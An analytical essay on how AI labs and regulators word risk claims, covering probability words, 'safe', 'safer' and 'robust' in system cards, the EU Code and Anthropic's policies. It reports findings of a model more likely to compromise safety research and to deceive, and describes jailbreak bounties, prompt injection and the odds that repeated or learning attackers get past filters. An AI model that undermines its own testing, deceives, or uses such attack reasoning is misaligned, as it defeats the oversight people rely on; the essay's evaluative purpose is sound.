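Adding numerical ranges to a report does not help people interpret its confidence levels. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) compared reports that used words alone with reports that added ranges, some of which were wider when confidence was lower, in experiments with 275 and 796 people. The ranges helped people interpret the probability words, but people still did not give wider estimates when confidence was low or adjust their decisions about military operations correctly. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and participants' approval of an operation then matched the stated confidence more closely. A lab that writes "moderate confidence, because we tested only in English" may therefore be easier to understand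 than one that gives only the label.

Even the people who write with these labels misread them. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists who were writing reports for the UN's climate panel. The panel's guidance defines "likely" as 66 to 100 percent and "very unlikely" as 0 to 10 percent, whatever the confidence level. Half of the ranges the scientists gave for "likely" fell within the official one when the term came with "high confidence", but only 18 percent did when it came with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42 to 20 percent. Medium confidence made the ranges slightly wider and pulled them towards 50 percent. One scientist refused to use the confidence scale, objecting that evidence and agreement could not "be squashed into a single confidence statement".

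An official is sometimes right to adjust a lab's estimate because the evidence is weak, but if the lab has already allowed for that weakness, the official will count it twice.

### The numbers behind "likely"

Readers disagree about how high a probability a word of confidence means. One person might always take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz that Adam Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. They disagreed most about the phrase "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40 to 50 percent chance.

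Official definitions help readers only a little. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, reviewed tests by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues of the wording used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the probabilities readers assigned to the panel's terms often failed to match the panel's definitions, and that giving readers the table of definitions helped only slightly. Readers also pulled their estimates towards the middle, so they overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

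Numbers work better inside the sentence than in a separate table. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an intelligence assessment with words, numerical ranges or both. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports that the ranges, with or without words, brought readers significantly closer to the intended meaning than words alone. Another approach is to fit the definitions to readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word lists from the probabilities that people already associated with each phrase, which worked better than the climate panel's list.

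Such lists would still be too coarse for the rarest AI risks. A lab that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million can truthfully call it "very unlikely". A reader who knows the climate panel's definition could take this to mean a chance as high as one in ten, which is 100,000 times the lab's estimate.

### A striking result from a small sample

People also misjudge evidence when they can see all of it. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes studies in which he and his fellow psychologist Dale Griffin found that people pay too much attention to what the two called the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. Strength is how extreme a result is, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. Weight, used roughly as Keynes used it, is the number of tosses in this example.

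Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three tosses make it 77 percent likely that the coin favours heads. Nineteen heads in 33 tosses make it 88 percent likely, although only 58 percent of the tosses were heads. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people were overconfident about small samples with extreme results and underconfident about large samples with moderate ones.

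If officials make the same mistake, they will overrate system A from the previous section, which passed all 100 of its tests, and underrate system B, which failed 50 of 100,000. Publishing the numbers would then only partly help, because many readers would see "no failures" and stop there. The lab could also publish the upper bound on each system's failure rate, which takes the sample size into account.

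The mistake can also cost money. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports on laboratory markets in which the strength and weight of information affected people's trading and wealth as well as their confidence.

Experts are often overconfident too. Tversky and Griffin cite studies of doctors, lawyers and engineers, and name weather forecasters as an exception, because forecasters quickly learn whether it rained. A lab that predicts its model will not cause a catastrophe gets no such regular feedback.

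### What words suggest besides a probability

Words can change a decision even when they stand for the same probability. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35 percent. Among participants who received only a number, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

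"Some possibility" directs attention to a treatment working and "quite uncertain" to it failing, so each phrase carries a recommendation. In the second experiment in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), words communicated recommendations more clearly than they communicated probabilities, and numbers did the reverse. A lab that writes "some possibility of misuse" may therefore alarm officials more than one that writes "misuse is uncertain", even if both labs have the same estimate.

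The word used to describe a risk can affect how readers judge it even when the text also gives the number. Teigen cites a study in which people learned that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 of 1,000 patients, and rated this as worse when the text called it a "high" risk than when it called it "low". The study concerned medical risks and not AI, but it suggests that adjectives may still matter when labs publish their results.

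"High risk" also mixes probability with severity, since it can mean that the harm is likely, grave, or both. One British health authority proposed calling any medical risk above 1 percent "high" and any below 0.01 percent "low". Students and doctors took "high" to mean about 40 to 50 percent and "low" to mean 5 to 10 percent, so their "low" was well inside the authority's "high" range.

People also soften bad news. Doctors may tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often correct for the understatement, but those who take it literally underestimate the risk. An official who reads "some residual risk" in a system card similarly has to guess how far the lab has softened its language.

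### Confidence as a sign of competence

People tend to believe confident speakers, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It can make sense, because speakers who sound sure commit themselves to a claim and lose more of their reputation if it is wrong.

*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) tested how far listeners hold speakers to this commitment. In two online experiments, with 108 and 109 people, participants read two witnesses' accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants then learned whether the witnesses were right, and after that how good their evidence had been. In one experiment, both were wrong but had a good excuse, because the passenger had an identical twin. In the other, both were right by luck, because the passenger's back had been turned to them. The table gives the share of participants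 who believed the confident witness over the hesitant one.

| What participants knew | Witnesses wrong, strong evidence | Witnesses right, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 63% | 65% |
| Also whether it was right | 22% | 74% |
| Also how good the evidence was | 63% | 49% |

Before participants had any other information, most believed the confident witness. He lost most of that support when he turned out to be wrong, but regained it when participants learned that his evidence had been strong. The lucky witness lost support even though he was right. Participants therefore judged the confident witness on his evidence as well as the outcome, but only once they knew what the evidence was.

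Regulators will often be unable to tell whether a lab's confidence is justified. California's officials cannot test a model, and a catastrophe that a lab calls unlikely will usually not happen, whether the lab tested its model well or badly. A lab that sounds more confident than its evidence allows may therefore gain credibility for years before its overconfidence harms it.

Collins and Mandel's results suggest that vague words may have a similar advantage. When forecasters gave an event a low probability, those who used words kept more credibility than those who used numbers if the event did not happen, but less if it did. Since low-probability harms usually don't happen, a lab may usually gain credibility by writing "unlikely" instead of a percentage.

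Calling a statement certain can make it sound more like a guess. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) compared plain statements with statements that a speaker called certain, in nine studies with 2,784 people. When a speaker told someone the time at night, 70 percent of participants assumed that the speaker had checked. When the speaker began with "I am certain", only 28 percent assumed this, and the rest thought the speaker was guessing. Similarly, "the filter blocked 1,900 of 2,000 attacks" may suggest better evidence than "we are certain that the filter works".

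A speaker's willingness to act can also mislead. Tversky and Chip Heath asked people who considered themselves experts in either football or politics to predict games and election results, then choose among bets that by their own estimates were equally likely to win. The participants preferred betting on their own subject to betting on a lottery, and preferred the lottery to the other subject. Yet they could expect to win about 70 percent of the lottery bets and only 60 percent of the bets on their own subject. Similarly, a lab may release a model more because it feels expert than because it estimates that the risk is low.

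### What carries over to AI regulation

These experiments tested military officers, intelligence analysts, climate scientists, students and members of the public, but none asked AI officials to judge a model. AI officials are still likely to confuse probability with confidence, because the same confusion appeared in laypeople, in analysts and in scientists who use the labels in their own writing. Officials should also be able to use separate statements of probability and confidence, since online respondents did so without training.

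The size of the effects is much less certain. Participants read a paragraph and answered within minutes, while an official at the EU AI Office can read the test results, question the lab and demand documents, so a single word should have less influence. The analysts in the hostage scenario given to the War College officers had nothing to gain from a raid, but a lab profits from a release, so officials may discount its confidence heavily. If they do, a careful lab with strong evidence will find it harder to be believed.

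The experiments are least informative about words such as "safe" and "robust", which labs use most. Researchers were able to count how often readers misread "likely" because the climate panel had assigned it a range. "Safe" and "robust" have no agreed range, so two officials can read them differently without either being wrong. Researchers could instead show officials the sentence "Our safeguards are robust" and ask what share of attacks the safeguards stop, how many attacks the lab tried, and what the lab will do if the claim proves false. If officials' answers to one question varied much less than their answers to the others, the component covered by that question would be the one they take "robust" to report.

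## What “safe” claims

A lab that says "the model is safe" leaves out which system it means, who will use the system and for what, which harm the system is safe from, and what the lab is comparing it with. Officials need these details before they can ask how likely the harm is, how well the lab has tested for it, or what the lab stands to lose if it is wrong.

### One model in two products

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, describing it as a model that "we've made safe for general use". On the same day it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.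 Anthropic warned that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage.

"Safe" therefore describes Fable 5, not the model inside it. A thief who copied the model's files would have its abilities without the classifiers. The glossary of the EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, generally requires a lab that assesses "the model" to include versions with few or no safeguards. A lab that called its model safe in a Model Report, but meant only the filtered product, would be assessing less than the Code requires. The same distinction applies to the newest release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one model and that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

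Removing the filters doesn't make the model unsafe in every use. Anthropic was willing to give Mythos 5 to chosen defenders, and it planned another version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without clearly stating what people can safely use it for. It adds that checking a model's safety is meaningless without a standard for the application. The first point seems right, but the second goes too far, because a lab can report a measured rate of harm in a stated use, and officials can dispute that rate before anyone has agreed on a limit.

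"General use" had meant use by everyone, but the US government later excluded most of the world's population. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an emergency export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide to comply. It has since restored access.

The third blank, the harm, is easy to overlook when a lab's safeguards deal mainly with misuse. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, points to results in the system card about other harms. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which malicious text overrides the user's instructions, and the model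 was worse at handling self-harm risks. All of this could be true and Anthropic could still be right that Fable 5 is safe from misuse by hackers.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. If so, a lab can improve its overall safety score by reducing mild harms, such as rude answers, while the risk of severe harm rises.

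Anthropic's automated assessment found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This doesn't contradict the sevenfold increase, because the two tests measured different behaviour. The sevenfold increase also doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, since it could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent or from 10 to 70 percent.

With the blanks filled in, a claim might read, "When Fable 5 is open to the public with its classifiers running, it makes a serious cyberattack no more likely than Opus 4.8 does." An official reading this would know what to check, but not how well Anthropic had tested the claim or what Anthropic would do if the claim were wrong.

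### Absolute, marginal and justified risk

Absolute risk is all the harm that might come about through a model. Marginal risk is the part of that harm that would not happen without the model. A lab can also argue that a risk is justified because the model's benefits outweigh it.

Suppose attackers use a new model in four serious cyberattacks a year, three of which they would otherwise have carried out with a rival's model. The absolute risk is four attacks a year and the marginal risk is one. Defenders also use the model to stop six attacks a year that they would otherwise have missed. A regulator with a limit of two attacks a year per model would call this model unsafe if the limit covered every attack that used it, but safe if the limit covered only additional attacks. A regulator that counted benefits would want the model on the market, because it reduces the total number of attacks by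 five a year.

A real model can get different verdicts too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low" but "higher than for previous Sonnet models". An official who sets a fixed limit above "very low" would call Sonnet 5 safe, but one who wants each new model to be at least as safe as the one it replaces would not.

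When Anthropic assesses misuse, it looks for "uplift", meaning help in causing serious harm that malicious actors could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. A good argument for this approach is that keeping a model off the market prevents little harm if attackers can switch to one that is just as good. The EU's Code applies similar logic to theft, exempting a model from the security duties if anyone can already download a more capable one.

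A model's marginal risk depends on which other models are available. If five labs sell equally capable models and attackers use each in four attacks a year, there are 20 attacks a year. Each lab can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is near zero, because attackers would switch to another lab's model if it withdrew its own. Yet if all five labs withdrew their models, the 20 attacks might stop. Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one model when nothing else will change, but regulators need to know the absolute risk when they write a rule that binds every lab.

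Labs also appeal to benefits. Anthropic cites Mythos-class models' work in securing critical software and speeding up drug research. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, recounts that OpenAI described its release of GPT-4 as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Such a claim depends on values as well as evidence, because the people who benefit from a model may not be the people harmed by an attack. An official can therefore accept all of a lab's figures and still reject its conclusion. Anthropic has moved its framework away from a promise about absolute risk, so readers can't assume that "safe" refers to an absolute level.

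### “Similarly safe or safer” in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice makes "safer" a defined term. If a lab can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the lab can skip some of its duties. The lab makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The lab must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a lab is assumed to know enough about its own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

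The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The lab does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The lab may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The lab knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

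For the second and third conditions, the lab must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

Only the benchmark condition requires new measurements. The others depend on what the lab foresees or knows, so a lab that investigates less may find them easier to meet, although the word "reasonably" limits how little it can do. The evidence also supports "no worse than the reference" better than it supports "safe". An older reference model need not have gone through the Code's assessment, and the new model may carry the same risks. Even at the same failure rate, a model with ten times as many users will produce ten times as many failures, which can mean more harm. An official would have to treat the larger number of users as one of the "other reasonable grounds", since the benchmarks don't measure it.

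A lab whose model meets the definition for a given risk no longer needs independent external evaluators for that risk. The lab also need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies, and if the model qualifies for every risk the lab has identified, the six-monthly updates end too. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a lab that trains three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. If the lab can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has few specific duties left for Sonnet and Haiku.

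This is a sensible use of scarce staff when the smaller models really are weaker copies, and the AI Office also receives the lab's reasons for thinking that the conditions hold. But a mistake about the reference model carries over to the models compared with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains similar reasoning, though not as a claim under the EU clause. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5's alignment risk to be very low, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw "no new concerning alignment properties". If the judgement about Fable 5 was too favourable, the one about Opus 5 probably is too. Under the Code, a lab whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and it can keep selling the newer model in the meantime.

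### Four claims from one clean test

Anthropic ran a bug bounty on Fable 5, inviting outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. A lab with a result like this can make four claims, each needing more support than the one before.

"Safe" can mean that testers saw no failure. This describes the evidence, and is true however good or bad the testers were, but it can leave out a near miss. For example, outside organisations that Anthropic hired found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

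The lab can say that the model passed, but that requires a pass mark, preferably one set before the lab saw the results. Anthropic had said it hoped to release abilities of this class to all users eventually, if it developed safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In June it concluded that they were "robust enough". Its announcement doesn't give the number of hours or the attacker success rate that would have led to the opposite conclusion. "Passed" links the evidence to a commitment, because the lab acts on the result, but an official who doesn't know the pass mark can't tell how demanding the test was.

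A claim that failures will be rare in use is about the outcome. Tests must resemble real use to support it, and as the example of system A showed, even 100 independent tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But real attackers can hold long conversations and invent new techniques. Anthropic also reports that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers, so the result is good evidence about users who give up after one refusal.

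A finite number of tests can't establish the last claim, that failure is impossible, and Anthropic doesn't make it. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible" and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore uses "safe" to mean that some attacks may succeed but it expects to catch them in time. An official who wanted to check that would have to test Anthropic's monitoring as well as its filters.

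### “Safe”, “safer” and “acceptable” in system cards

Labs use these words for all three components. The short phrases in the table come from Anthropic's own documents and, for OpenAI and Google, from Samadi's account of their release documents. The OpenAI and Google documents are older than Anthropic's.

| Wording | Product | What it mainly reports |
|---|---|---|
| "safe for general use" | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Commitment: Anthropic has released it. A good outcome is implied, without a rate |
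| "very low alignment risk" | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Outcome, without a number |
| "no new concerning alignment properties" | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Evidence: what the assessment turned up |
| "medium" overall risk | GPT-4o (OpenAI, in Samadi) | Outcome, on OpenAI's own scale |
| tests as a "lower bound" on risk | o1 (OpenAI, in Samadi) | Evidence: further testing could reveal more ability |
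| "acceptable for deployment" | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, in Samadi) | Commitment: Google's decision to release it |

A claim that risk is "acceptable" can rest on quite different grounds. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Meta found that Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology, but called the residual risk acceptable after adding safeguards. Meta's conclusion no longer holds if someone breaks the safeguards, while Google's depends mainly on whether it measured the model's abilities correctly.

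Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its argument about absolute risk into separately graded claims, which gives readers more to dispute. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious hidden tendency to act against the developer's intentions across many situations, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can combine into a strong one only if they are fairly independent. If each of four arguments alone would lower a 50 percent chance to 25 percent, four independent ones would lower it to about 1.2 percent. If all four relied on the same evidence, the chance would stay at 25 percent.

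Sometimes "safety" refers to an activity. De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed public statements by leading generative AI companies and concluded that they normalise safety as a practice of experiment and anticipation. A company can truthfully say it practises safety in this sense before it has any results.

"Safer" is often the easiest word to support, because the lab only has to show that an older model did worse. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, examined how much of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card relies on such comparisons. Two annotators collected every claim about what the system could or could not do, or about a threat OpenAI had reduced, and agreed on a list of 74 with a third expert. For each claim, they inferred the requirement OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet, which gave 22 requirements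 that the card never explicitly states as requirements.

Nine of the 22 compare GPT-5 with earlier models. They include claims of fewer hallucinations, less deception and "safer performance" across several kinds of harm. A model could satisfy all nine and still be dangerous if the earlier models were dangerous enough.

The evidence was also uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological abilities, and half of the evidence on that subject was about safeguards. For chemical risks, OpenAI relied on those safeguards and a single threshold assessment, while for biological risks it had three further lines of argument. OpenAI supported fairness with one claim, the raw results of a benchmark for social bias, and did not define "fair". On emotional dependency, Khuu and colleagues looked for a testable requirement and instead found a plan for future research.

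Counting claims is a crude way to measure evidence, since one good experiment can outweigh ten weak ones. The results also cover only one system card, and the annotators wrote the requirements, which OpenAI might have worded differently. Khuu and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who write system cards to see whether they agree. Even with these limits, the exercise is useful because an official can ask a lab which requirement a given result is supposed to meet.

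Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models themselves. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because the results depended on internal test systems, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices at the other labs. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more about how its models compare with rivals' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training.

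Simula's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic reported the declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. An official who read only the summary would have missed them, because they appeared only in the card's results for individual harms. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Simula also objected to a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outside evaluator who unknowingly triggered it could underestimate what the model can do.

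### One word for safety and security

Chinese engineers usually translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. Zhao (2026) argues in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*") that using one word for both makes technical claims harder to challenge.

Zhao explains that safety is mainly about the harm a system might do to its surroundings, for example through a fault or design error, while security is mainly about the harm that attackers and other threats might do to the system. The two call for different evidence, such as failure rates for safety and tests of access controls for security. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a stronger focus on national security and crime. A Chinese translation that used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" would hide the change.

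Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer claims to have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker could bypass the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car's sensors interpret the road. This is a security problem that invalidates a safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not for evidence that the update check works.

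Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. *Anbao* is already a common word for the protection of people and buildings. The main objection is that *anquan* is fixed in China's cybersecurity and data security laws and in many technical standards. Zhao would therefore keep the official names and introduce *anbao* in papers, textbooks and project documents. Another objection is that safety and security overlap too much to separate. Zhao replies that engineers have to distinguish them before they can study how one affects the other. The argument rests on examples and an analysis of standards, so it doesn't establish how often reviewers miss a problem because *anquan* can mean either.

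As in Chinese, a single word covers both safety and security in German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*). The relevant chapter of the EU's Code is called "Safety and Security", and the Code's official text is only in English. Having two words doesn't settle every case, though. Fable 5's cyber filters defend the model against people trying to manipulate it, which is security, but their purpose is to stop the model from helping those people harm others, which Anthropic calls making it "safe".

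## What “robust” claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 after judging its safeguards "robust enough". Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions get worse, but they disagree about which conditions count. Climate scientists use the word to grade evidence, and companies often use it to praise their own procedures.

### What engineers mean

Engineers use "robust" for several different properties. A filter that blocks questions about making dangerous viruses might keep working when questions differ from its training examples (for instance, because they are in Portuguese), when someone deliberately tries to get past it, or when part of the system breaks. A filter can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a persistent attacker may get past a filter that works in forty languages, and even a filter that nobody can get past gives no protection while it is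 switched off.

*Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. For a filter, it matters what the model does when the filter fails. If the filter crashes and the model returns an error, users lose some time, but if the model answers anyway, anyone can get a harmful answer without any skill. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it would treat an outage in which the model keeps answering as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available.

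### Definitions in standards and law

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A related standard on software quality, ISO/IEC 25059, uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance". The software website arc42 notes that software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task.

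"Any circumstances" includes unfamiliar inputs, attacks and faults, but no finite set of tests could show that a filter meets this standard. The definition also compares a system only with its own earlier performance. A filter that stops half of all attacks both in the lab and in real use has maintained its level, while one that falls from 99 percent to 95 percent has not. Officials would still prefer the second filter because it stops more attacks.

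The US standards agency NIST uses a weaker phrase in its AI Risk Management Framework, "a variety of circumstances", and covers deliberate attacks mainly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". NIST also publishes a glossary, which Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*. According to its web page, the glossary aims to make readers aware of a term's several meanings without declaring one correct. A lab that cites the glossary for "robust" has therefore not told an official which meaning it intends.

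Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not define robustness. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems. The next paragraph covers deliberate attacks, under cybersecurity.

| | What must hold up | Conditions | Deliberate attack |
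|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Included |
| NIST framework | Level of performance | A variety of circumstances | Mainly under "secure and resilient" |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not defined | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Under cybersecurity |

When labs call their safeguards robust, they usually mean that the safeguards resist attack. NIST and the AI Act mostly put that meaning under other headings. Article 15 of the Act does not govern general-purpose models as such, so a lab is free to use the word differently. But an official who knows the word from Article 15 could misread a claim about resisting attackers as a claim about handling faults.

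The ISO/IEC documents are not fully consistent with each other either. ISO/IEC (2021) lists robustness and reliability side by side as desirable properties, while ISO/IEC (2023) cites a quality model in which robustness is part of reliability. According to the 2023 standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis, meaning a mathematical argument that covers every input in a stated range. This distinction is useful to officials because the results that labs publish about their filters are statistical.

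A draft of another part of the ISO/IEC series separately defines "stability" as giving the same output when the input changes in specified ways. By that definition, a filter that let every dangerous question through, however the user worded it, would be perfectly stable.

### Robust evidence and robust processes

The UN climate panel's reports use "robust" as the top grade for evidence, above "medium" and "limited", based on the evidence's type, amount, quality and consistency. Robust evidence can show that a safeguard is weak, as it does for the lab that got past its own filter in 20,000 of 100,000 attempts. If a lab writes that it has "robust test results", an official can't tell whether it means that the safeguards did well or that the testers were thorough.

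In corporate prose, "robust" is often used to describe effort. A lab that says it has "a robust review process" has told readers that it holds reviews, and perhaps that many people attend them, but the reviewers may have approved every model they considered. The claim becomes evidence about a model only when the lab adds what the reviewers found.

A single document can use "robust" in more than one of these ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), about a coding model, reports on the model's "robustness" to jailbreaks. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests that the model should refuse and measured how often it avoided giving a disallowed answer. The result describes an outcome, but only for known attacks. OpenAI also created new training data to make the model more robust to prompt injection. It wrote the test that measured the improvement too, so a good score could partly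 reflect similarity between the training data and the test.

The card later describes default settings that cut off the model's network access and confine its edits to one workspace. OpenAI designed these to provide "a robust baseline for risk mitigation". Here "robust" describes what OpenAI intended, and users can loosen the settings.

Anthropic also uses "robust" to describe an intention. In February, it described ASL-3, its stronger tier of safeguards, as corresponding to "the goal of being robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. A lab can have that goal no matter how often its filter fails.

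Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is sometimes more specific. Its recommendations to the whole industry on novel biological and chemical weapons call for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. An official can see which attackers Anthropic has in mind, but the policy doesn't quantify "unlikely" or "reliably".

### One failure in 1,000 attempts

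Suppose attacks on a safeguard are independent and one in 1,000 succeeds. The lab can truthfully report that the safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attacks. But an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). The chance reaches 50 percent after about 700 attempts and 95 percent after about 3,000. To reduce the chance over 1,000 attempts to 1 percent, the lab would need a safeguard that fails once in 100,000 attempts.

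If one answer is enough to do the damage, a lab that calls its model "robust" should report the 63 percent figure for the whole campaign, because attackers decide how often to try. The 0.1 percent rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many harmful answers the model will give across all its users.

Neither figure is enough for a long project. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. At one success in 1,000, thirty answers would take 30,000 attempts on average, which gives the lab many chances to notice. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could get thirty answers from about thirty requests. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, especially those that leave the model's abilities intact. It concedes that a short session might also give meaningful help, in which case it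 would have less confidence in its safeguards.

A lab could report all of this in two sentences: "Our filter fails in 0.1 percent of attempts, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts gets at least one answer 63 percent of the time. Skilled testers needed an average of 400 hours to find a universal jailbreak."

### An attacker who learns

The 63 percent figure is correct only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. If the filter fails on only one kind of request in every 1,000, someone who keeps repeating a single kind still has just a 0.1 percent chance of success.

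A skilled attacker succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because each refusal helps them decide what to try next. Suppose the attacker starts with the same one-in-1,000 chance but learns enough to double it after every 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success within 500 attempts is then about 96 percent, compared with 39 percent for independent attempts. After one success, later attempts are no longer independent at all, since the attacker can reuse the method, sell it or publish it.

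Defenders learn as well. Anthropic found that many known jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one might also block others that nobody had discovered. By February 2026 it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks it knew about, though this took longer than it had hoped. A failure rate measured before a fix may be out of date afterwards. The current rate could be lower because of the fix, or higher if attackers have also learned.

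The result also depends on who attacks. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month take part in the programme. Yet the UK AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August report. thezvi doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find. Anthropic recognises that bounties work less well if a jailbreak would sell for more on the black market.

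### Anthropic's classifier pledge

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, uses "robust" in an unusually specific way. To address the risk that a model helps people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Those initial classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. The specifics may change, but Anthropic promises to keep "equally or more robust measures" in place.

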